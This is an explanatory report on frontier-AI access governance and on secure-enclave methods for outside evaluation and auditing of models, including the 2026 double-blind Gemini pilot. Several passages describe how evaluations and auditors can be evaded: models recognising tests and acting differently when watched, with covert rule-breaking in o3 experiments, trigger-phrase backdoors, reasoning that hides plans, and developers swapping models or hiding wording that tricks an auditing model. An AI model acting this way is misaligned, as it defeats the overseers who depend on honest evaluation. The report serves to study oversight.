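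Officials have been reluctant to describe the government's role as approval. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release and has a say in which "trusted partners" get them early. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that companies would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the June letters, in which Lutnick decided who could use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

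Few people know how a company gets on the list. In August the White House showed its framework to leading AI companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry was equally uninformed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that businesses were eager to join a programme that only the administration understood. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the system a "de facto" licensing regime.

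The executive order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities, which makes sense because publishing them would help attackers and let developers prepare for the tests. It is much less clear why the criteria for choosing partners should be secret. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but warned that such broad discretion could allow "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic's history with the Pentagon suggests that this risk is real.

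Companies may use Aadhaar for very broad purposes, but those purposes are written down. A lender that wants to use Aadhaar can read the rules, see which ministry to apply to, and compare its case with approvals the government has announced. A hospital that wants Mythos 5 can do none of this. If the government refuses it or never considers it, the hospital has no published rule to cite in a complaint.

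The framework shares one of Aadhaar's better features. During the government's review, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Those logs could show whether anyone not on the list had gained access, but not whether the list was fair.

The list has also begun to affect testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In September 2026 the White House wanted the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute received them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute could still report its findings honestly, but it would be less independent if it needed another government's permission to start testing.

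### A corridor for India

Chaudhuri (2026) anticipated this problem in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, which proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States on 18 May, almost a month before the order. Anthropic had announced an earlier version of Mythos in April and given it to a few dozen US enterprises. Britain's institute was the only foreign body with access, and the Indian government was in talks for access.

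Under the proposal, the two governments would agree on the assurances that Indian companies and officials must give, and US companies could then lawfully provide their best models to anyone who gave those assurances. Chaudhuri expects US allies such as Japan and Britain to get access first, because they already have procedures for handling controlled technology. India isn't a treaty ally, and it has needed the White House to push for export waivers for items such as jet engines.

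Chaudhuri's argument for why Washington should agree is mostly commercial. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion in India in eight months, and India could make business difficult for US companies if they withheld their best products. India's own models are behind, and he thinks it would be close to reckless to let a closed Chinese model look for flaws in Indian systems, given the disputed border. But many Indian developers are happy to build on open Chinese models, which have improved since he wrote. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

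The proposal defers the difficult part, which is working out the assurances. India could vouch for a bank, and the bank could use Aadhaar to confirm that the person using the model was its employee. American officials would still want to know what that employee did with the model, which Aadhaar can't be used to determine. The corridor would also depend on continued American goodwill. The June order made no exception for allies, so unless the agreement bound the Commerce Department, an Indian bank with every assurance in place could have lost access the same evening as everyone else.

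### Who, whether and what for

"Yes, this user may proceed" can combine three separate judgements, and in June 2026 three different bodies were making them.

| Judgement | Question | Who made it for Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the person or organisation it claims to be? | Persona, for some accounts |
| Entitlement | May this person or organisation use the model? | The Commerce Department, by nationality and then by list |
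| Use | Is this request acceptable? | Anthropic's classifiers |

A correct answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the next, as with Airtel's retailers, who had valid licences and real customers. Suppose a security engineer works for an electricity company on the list. Her identity document is genuine and her employer is entitled to Mythos 5. She asks the model to find flaws in her own company's control software, which is work the government wanted to allow. A request to find flaws in a competitor's software could look identical, but it may be the start of an attack.

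Anthropic handles this uncertainty in opposite ways for its two models. It is strict about who can use Mythos 5 but less strict about how they use it, because it trusts the few partners who have access. Almost anyone can use Fable 5, so Anthropic has to be strict about how they use it. Fable's classifiers block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. The improved classifier that ended the June dispute flags more innocent coding work than before. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it admits is a real disadvantage with customers.

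The order tested users' nationality to address a problem with how the models are used. Such a test appeals to governments because nationality seems like a fact that someone can look up, while assessing the purpose of a request takes judgement. Under the order, however, no user could do anything to earn a "yes". By contrast, when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can also reword it.

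An operator could make refusals easier to challenge by stating which of the three judgements had failed, just as Aadhaar's error codes distinguish a bad fingerprint from an agency without the right licence. A user with a blurred passport photo would then know to take another, and a company missing from the list would know to complain to the government rather than Anthropic. If the failed judgement was the one about use, the operator would have to give less detail, because explaining exactly which words set off a classifier would also help an attacker.

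## The 2026 test of a Gemini model in a sealed processor

In the summer of 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google DeepMind their questions. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched that January. The model and the questions were both placed inside an enclave, a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its memory.

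Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Half of its thirty authors are affiliated with Google and the rest with other participants, so the participants are describing their own work.

### Handing over the test or the model

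Suppose AVERI has written 1,000 questions to test whether a model will help someone make a bomb. If it sends them through Google's ordinary service, Google receives every question as readable text. Google can promise not to store the questions, as developers do, but they may still end up in the next model's training data. That model could then do well because it was trained on the test questions, a problem known as *contamination*. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite one study that, by their reading, found leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which leaks inflated scores more for larger models.

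The alternative is for Google to give AVERI the weights, with all the risks of releasing a copy. As far as Trask, Messing and colleagues know, no developer has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model just to keep a test secret. In practice, the evaluator usually gives up secrecy instead. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

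Even if the questions are secret, a developer could cheat by picking its best-behaved version for the test. One developer tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking site and published the best result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta and places the trials before the release of Llama 4. If every run of a secret test needs the evaluator's approval, the evaluator can at least count the attempts.

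### Secrets burned into a chip

Chip makers designed enclaves for people who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. The owner of a computer can normally read everything in its memory, and could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back made-up results.

An enclave's protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign data. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, signatures no longer prove that they came from a genuine chip.

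The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A data-centre technician who copied the memory would get only encrypted data, although researchers have defeated some enclaves' protections by tampering with the memory hardware.

None of this helps if the software inside the enclave sends the data out itself, so the customer also needs to know what that software is. As the enclave starts, the system computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Each layer hashes the next before handing control to it, so no layer can load without being recorded. The chip signs the full set of hashes, called *measurements*, to produce an *attestation report*.

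The measurements describe the software at the moment it loads. With an ordinary operating system, an administrator could later log in remotely and change the program, and the signed report would not show the change. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled.

Enclaves on ordinary processors have existed for years, but large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 matters most for AI governance because its enclave is on the AI chip itself. The paper also says that using enclaves to prove things to a regulator still needs research and development.

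### What each side checks before sending anything

A measurement is a hash, a long string of characters that shows the enclave is running some particular software but not which software. With *reproducible builds*, the software's makers publish source code that compiles into exactly the same file every time, so anyone can compile it and check whether its hash matches the one in the report. Most users will never do this, but one person who finds a mismatch and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

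AVERI would then make several checks, and would send its questions only if everything matched. It traces the signature on the report back to the chip maker's certificate. It sends the enclave a random number and looks for that number in the report, to make sure that an old report isn't being replayed. It compares every measurement with the value it expects. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and AVERI uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

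Nobody outside the chip maker can check the chip's firmware, the lowest layer, because its source code is secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since anyone using the chip already relies on the chip maker's certificates. They also point out that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't use it to target one of them. For the same reason, a serious flaw in the firmware would expose all of them.

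### Two parties who distrust each other

All this protects one customer from the owner of the machine. AVERI and Google also needed protection from each other.

Computer scientists have a standard puzzle for this, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short public program that takes both balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation report to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then sends in a balance. As in an Aadhaar check, each side gets a one-word answer about a record it never sees, but there is no UIDAI holding the records. A bank can narrow down a customer's age by repeating an Aadhaar check with different guesses. Neither millionaire can do the same to the other's wealth with invented balances unless the other agrees to each run, because the program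 stops after one answer.

AI evaluations are harder because the code can be secret. The code that runs Gemini contains Google's trade secrets, so Google doesn't want AVERI to read it. But AVERI shouldn't approve code it can't read, because that code might, for instance, copy the questions and send them to Google.

Trask, Messing and colleagues get round this by breaking the code into smaller pieces until they reach ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which contain no secrets and come from public software libraries. Google can black out the parts of its code that show how it combines these operations. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, which includes addition but excludes anything that communicates over a network. AVERI doesn't learn how the model works, but it knows that the hidden code can't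 send AVERI's questions anywhere. AVERI can hide parts of its own grading code from Google in the same way.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, the non-profit behind much of this software, first tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the experiment, which involved no real secrets. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

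Each side also prepared a mock version of what it was pretending to protect, in the same format but with invented contents. A researcher could write the test code and try it on the mock versions. Both organisations then read and approved the code before it ran on the originals.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time proposing, reading and approving. Participants complained of too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

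In the rehearsal, the researcher could still see one secret, the model's full architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together). This did no harm with GPT-2, but Google would not have accepted it for Gemini, so the 2026 design needed redacted code.

### How the Gemini evaluation worked

In the 2026 design, an evaluation goes as follows:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, a stand-in that accepts and returns the right kind of data but has no real model behind it. The evaluator writes its test code against this.
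2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. In return it gets one privilege, the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
4. Both upload their code, blacked out where necessary, along with the weights or the questions, over encrypted connections.
5. Each reads what it can of the other's code and confirms that the hidden parts stick to the agreed list. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
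6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

OpenMined's program PySyft manages the uploads and approvals. For the pilot, it ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU.

AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, which keeps some questions in reserve. No model had ever processed the ones AVERI used. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute brought its own private set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

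The pilot used a modest model. Google calls it the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview to June 2025, more than a year before the pilot. The model had to fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights would need at least 13 such GPUs for the weights alone. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many machines.

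Others have already used more than one GPU. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, a company that sells this kind of hosting, reports a test that ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight newer NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Confidential mode slowed ordinary use by about 5–7%, and slowed the model much more when testers also read its internal computations. For the Gemini pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues give a figure of less than 5%, which they took from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it. Both figures are small. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider the legal agreements and code review the main obstacle, as the rehearsal had suggested.

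### What came out

The paper's overview of the design shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave, but AVERI received the model's answers in encrypted form, and its staff decrypted and graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

Releasing the answers put the weights at little extra risk, since any paying customer can read Gemini's answers. But it meant that the chip's signature covered the software that produced the answers and not the verdict on them, which people at AVERI reached outside the enclave. Google therefore had to trust AVERI's assessment of how its model had done.

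AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. The participants published no safety score and didn't disclose how many questions they asked. The public therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

### Where Google still had to be trusted

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways that Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge, and all three increased AVERI's dependence on Google.

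The most important limitation was that Google did not confine the hidden code to the agreed list. Doing so would have required running Gemini using only functions from public libraries, which turned out to be too much engineering work for the project. Some proprietary functions stayed in, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither read all the code that handled its questions nor rely on the list to restrict that code.

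The operating system was also harder to check than it should have been. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and an outside party validates the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can compile an identical file and compare hashes. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is fair for accidental leaks, which are much of what evaluators worry about, because the prompts never entered the systems that normally log what users type. It is too strong if Google is willing to cheat. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the entire attestation infrastructure. Google didn't control all of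 it, since Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, but it owned the model, the data centre and the enclave's attestation service. Using another company's cloud, as in the 2024 rehearsal, would have separated some of those roles.

Trask, Messing and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could contain a very capable model during a hacking test. They suggest that if the model tampered with its own weights or the surrounding software, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. But the system they describe takes its measurements as software loads, so it would detect this tampering only if something kept measuring while the model ran. Their own example of an administrator who changes the code after the chip has signed the report shows the same problem.

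### Was it the model the public uses?

AVERI knew that a model inside the enclave had answered its questions, but the paper describes no way for it to confirm that the model was the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that Google sells. The attestation report covered the software but not the weights, which Google streamed in as the enclave started up. A developer could have cheated by supplying a more cautious version, and every signature would still have been valid.

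AVERI would have needed a hash of the weights and a second hash from the public service to compare it with, which Google doesn't provide. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Vertex AI, through which businesses use Gemini, does not offer customers execution inside an enclave. Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, doesn't either.

An evaluator could get weaker evidence by sending the same harmless questions to both models and comparing the answers. Suppose a substitute would answer a fraction d of questions differently, and both models are set to give the same answer every time to the same question. The chance that n randomly chosen questions reveal at least one difference is

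1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If the models differ on 1% of questions, asking 300 gives about a 95% chance of catching the swap. If they differ on 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 questions. This check works reasonably well against a careless substitution, but it would probably miss a model altered only in how it responds to requests for nerve agents, because the harmless questions would never reveal the difference.

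*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a prototype that deals with the problem more directly. An enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When a member of the public wants to use the model, a second enclave loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log, and runs the model only if the two match. Each answer comes with signed evidence that the model with the published score produced it. A user who received a dangerous answer could take that evidence to a regulator.

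A yes/no check is useful here. The user can ask whether this is the audited model and get a reliable answer without learning anything about the weights. As long as the enclaves remain secure, the user doesn't have to take the developer's word for it.

The prototype was very slow, mainly because it used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. Costs are per 100,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process.

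| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

At these speeds, a 400-token answer takes more than three and a half minutes in the enclave and two seconds on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since adding the enclave only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on GPUs might cut the overhead to about five times. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a much smaller slowdown of 5–7% for a far larger model.

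To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the prototype used a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight less precisely. The design lets a developer audit the small copy and sell the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of the copy a valid approximation. Their results give some reason for caution, because the quantised model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the fuller version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Auditing the copy may be good enough for a low-stakes product, but the signed statement can't prove that both versions refuse the same requests.

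Identical weights can behave differently in use, because a company may put filters around a model, adjust its internal signals as it runs, or change how it picks each next word. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes hashing all of these together with the weights and recording every change in a log that nobody can secretly edit. An auditor would then judge whether the settings match what the company has promised. This would cover changes like the one in June 2026, when Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak by adding a new classifier around the model. It would also create a lot of work, since a company that adjusts its filters every week would produce a new hash every week, and someone would have to decide which changes require a new test.

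Someone also has to specify which hash is correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency using AI to assess grant applications sign a list of approved hashes and put it in a public log before any assessment begins. A verifier independent of the agency then checks each enclave against the list. The agency therefore can't switch models later and claim it had approved the new one from the start.

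### Several parties in place of UIDAI

A bank that relies on Aadhaar trusts UIDAI alone to keep the record and make the comparison. An enclave requires trust in several parties, any one of which could still compromise the result.

| Party | In the Gemini pilot | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Intel and NVIDIA | They leak the chips' secrets or certify a fake chip |
| Cloud provider | Google | It vouches for an enclave that isn't what it appears to be |
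| Code reviewers | AVERI, Singapore's institute, Google and OpenMined | They miss a way for data to get out |
| Model owner | Google | It supplies a different model, or hides a leak in code nobody else can read |
| Evaluator | AVERI and Singapore's institute | It grades badly or misreports the result |

If everything works as designed, the cloud provider can't read the data without the chip maker's help, whereas a dishonest UIDAI would need no one's help. This is a real improvement, and it resembles the proposal by Agrawal and colleagues to have a regulator hold the keys while a hospital holds the records. The pilot achieved less of this improvement because Google filled two of the five roles and shared a third.

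The enclave also hides the auditor's questions from the operator, whereas UIDAI can read every request it gets. AI audits need this protection because a developer could train its next model on the questions. The pilot came close to providing it.

Unlike UIDAI, Google has a stake in the answer, so the evaluator's independence matters more than a bank's. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work, and AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research. It does accept free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. This arrangement may not last as auditing grows, because from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, which will need funding. Brundage has suggested pooling money from the industry, or letting companies pay for an auditor but not choose it.

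The chip makers are harder to replace. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the signature of the one it trusts. A false result would then go unnoticed only if every enclave produced it. But each enclave would need to hold the weights and the questions, so a breach of any one could leak both.

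## Examining a model's internals without receiving its weights

The Gemini pilot hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google, but the evaluators saw only the model's answers. Many researchers think answers alone are not enough to judge the most capable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access lets outsiders scrutinise a model more closely, and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also describes a gap between the auditing systems that people could build and the ones that exist.

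### Why answers may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If someone has trained a model to write sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, an auditor who never types that phrase will see nothing wrong. In a discussion of the paper on its website, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that rigorous testing of the most dangerous systems probably requires white-box techniques, and mentions secure rooms as a way to prevent theft.

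The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also argue that tests can't rule out worse behaviour than they find. If the most harmful answer in 10,000 tests is a recipe for a small explosive, the auditor knows that the model can do at least that much harm, but it may be able to do more. They propose altering the model's weights or internal computations during tests to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't elicit.

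A newer problem is that models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with AVERI, lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had speculated about this in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the test and could still do harm afterwards.

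Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3 to try to measure how reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't rewrite a model's reasoning halfway through, so no black-box test could have produced this result.

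A model may also recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found them 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned a test in its reasoning only 0.8% of the time. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into sentences, gave 16%. Those translations sometimes contain invented details, so the o3 experiment, which changed what the model did, is better evidence.

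Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from deeper access, but much of its evidence comes from the developers' own reports. It asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as a company's internal ones, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. In July 2026, Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* went further, arguing that even a thorough examination of the finished model would not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It proposed that outsiders also examine the training, including earlier versions of the model, what the training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

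### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned these demands into three levels of access, each including everything in the level before, and matched them to three phrases in the European Union's code of practice.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Time | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read answers and chains of thought, switch safety filters off, test versions without safety training | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
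| 2 | See the probability of each possible word, retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, see how the filters respond | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
| 3 | Read and change the model's internal computations, choose what retraining rewards, examine the filters directly | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The evaluator also gets more information at each level, up to a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the second level today. But outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, much less than even the lowest level requires. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, and Brundage and colleagues found that any access still depended largely on the developer's discretion.

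At the lowest level, a developer can answer some questions about its own tests with a yes or no. OpenAI assured METR, another testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is very close to an Aadhaar check, since OpenAI compared METR's claim with a record METR never saw. But METR had no way to check the comparison, and OpenAI had a much bigger stake in the answer than UIDAI has in whether someone's date of birth matches.

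### What a developer risks

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to allow outside evaluations. Hurel and colleagues, in a Google-funded project, list seven kinds of security risk from such evaluations, ranging from theft of the model to logins that still work after the evaluation ends.

Deeper access also gives a dishonest evaluator more to misuse. An evaluator who can switch off the safety filters could have the model help with a real cyberattack. Studying the filters also teaches evaluators how to get past them, and that knowledge would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

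Even the probabilities of words can reveal part of a model's design. Just before a language model chooses a word, it holds a list of d numbers that summarise the text so far. It multiplies this list by a fixed table to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible words. The sets of scores can therefore vary in only d independent ways, so anyone who collects somewhat more than d sets can calculate d. Developers often keep d secret because it indicates how big the model is. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used outputs like these to work out such design details.

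Developers also point out how much their own staff know. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's internal safety work. That is probably right about expertise, but it gives the public little reason to believe internal results that nobody outside the company has checked.

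Charnock and colleagues expect developers to manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire, rooms where auditors read documents under supervision, and non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement has the same weakness as UIDAI's rules on e-KYC data, because it lets the company punish a leak but can't undo one.

### Pour Demain's glass box

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has worked on a technical alternative. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, examined how outsiders could securely look inside general-purpose models. A later paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, proposes a "de facto glass-box" design, in which an evaluator can observe a model as it runs but cannot take it away.

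The weights and the evaluator's tests go into an enclave. The evaluator can only choose from a standard set of measurements to run on the weights, called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four kinds of measurement.

Suppose a developer says it has removed a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but an evaluator suspects that it only taught the model to refuse. The evaluator could record the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes, and look for traces of the chemistry while the model is refusing. They could also *steer* the model by adding to those numbers, for example to weaken the pattern associated with refusal, and check whether it then gives a recipe for a nerve agent.

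Many large models also divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each word. The open model GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, has 256 experts and picks eight at a time, according to Vultr's *GLM 5.1*. The evaluator could check whether questions about nerve agents go to experts that ordinary chemistry questions don't use. The fourth measurement, *input gradients*, shows how much a slight change to each part of the question would change the output, and so which words set off the refusal.

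The results of these requests depend on the weights, so enough results would reveal the weights even though no request returns them directly. For example, a layer might turn 6,000 numbers into another 6,000 by multiplying them by a table of 36 million weights. Each recorded input and output gives 6,000 equations, so 6,000 suitable recordings give 36 million, enough to solve for every weight. At two bytes per number, the recordings take up only 144 megabytes.

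So the design also sends all results through an export stage, which restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. An evaluator could analyze the 144 megabytes of recordings in detail inside and take out only a summary, such as the share of questions on which the model showed traces of the forbidden chemistry.

The formal part of the design is a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack the system and what they can do. The paper uses it to argue that the export stage limits how much of the model an evaluator could extract. It also describes three setups that spread trust differently among the parties, in the hope that more developers will accept one. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the measuring layer still had to be built and tested.

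### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain then tested the main parts together on GLM-5.1, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial had no secrets to protect. The trial showed that the tools run inside an enclave at this scale, but it did not show that a developer would trust them with a closed model.

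McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of the difference comes from how the measuring tool makes the model run.

An ordinary processor has to send a GPU hundreds of instructions for each word or word fragment. To save time, the software usually records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. vllm-lens attaches small programs to the model's layers to copy out the activations as each layer runs, but a replay skips those programs. The tool therefore has to turn the recording off and send every instruction separately. In an enclave, the link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, which adds time to each message, and the tool sends hundreds of messages instead of one.

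McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this by turning the recording off without using the measuring tool. The enclave then added 33.1%, almost as much as with the tool. They suggest turning the recording off only for the layers under examination, which should recover some of the speed.

Their timings also show a larger slowdown that the figure of 33–38% leaves out, from the measuring tool itself. A task that took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use took 1.567 seconds with the tool, about three and a half times as long, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an encrypted enclave, almost five times as long. (These timings seem to come from another model, since the post gives GLM-5.1's percentages separately.) Such a slowdown would be ruinous for a commercial service but easily manageable for an audit of a few thousand questions.

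### An auditor that releases one bit

In Pour Demain's design, a person outside the enclave studies the measurements. The blog post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave. This auditor would read a company's private material and release only a short verdict. It is meant for records such as training code and logs rather than a model's activations, so the two designs would help with different parts of an audit.

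Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer trains its models on their own chains of thought. Such training could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it plans something else. The developer doesn't want to show anyone its training code. The two sides agree on a *plan*, which sets out what data goes in, which code and prompts run on it, and what comes out. Both sign the plan, and the enclave runs nothing else. The last step can be a few lines of ordinary code that let through only a yes or a no, so even a confused or manipulated AI model can't release more than one bit per run.

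Writing the plan is much of the work. For example, the developer might let another AI model grade its model's chains of thought without training on them directly, and the two sides have to settle whether that counts as training on them. They also need to try the prompts on invented data, because a small change in wording may change the verdict. Negotiating the plan requires people on both sides who understand how AI models respond to prompts.

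Both sides can inspect the auditing model because it is open. But the developer can test sentences on its own copy until one reliably produces a "no", and then hide that sentence in a comment in its code. A closed auditing model would be harder to trick this way, but then at least one side would have to trust a model it couldn't inspect.

The auditor will also make mistakes. It might find code that trains on chains of thought and report a violation, even though the code belongs to a small experiment that never affected a product. The design therefore lets the developer appeal by submitting evidence about the experiment or proposing a better question. The enclave processes the appeal using prompts that both sides have signed. A dishonest developer might use appeals to find wording that gets past the auditor, so a public log records every attempt and whether it succeeded. An honest developer's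 log would show only an occasional correction, so a long record of failed appeals would suggest that the developer is searching for wording that produces a "no".

The answer covers only the data the enclave receives, so a developer could connect the enclave to one training system and do the forbidden training on another. To address this, the proposal has an auditor first work inside the company to learn how its systems fit together and decide which questions are worth asking. METR has already had a tester working inside Anthropic in a somewhat similar way. The enclave then returns an answer to the agreed question, perhaps once a week. The auditor comes back from time to time to check that the enclave is still connected to the real system and to look for new questions, so the regulator would have to trust the developer only between visits.

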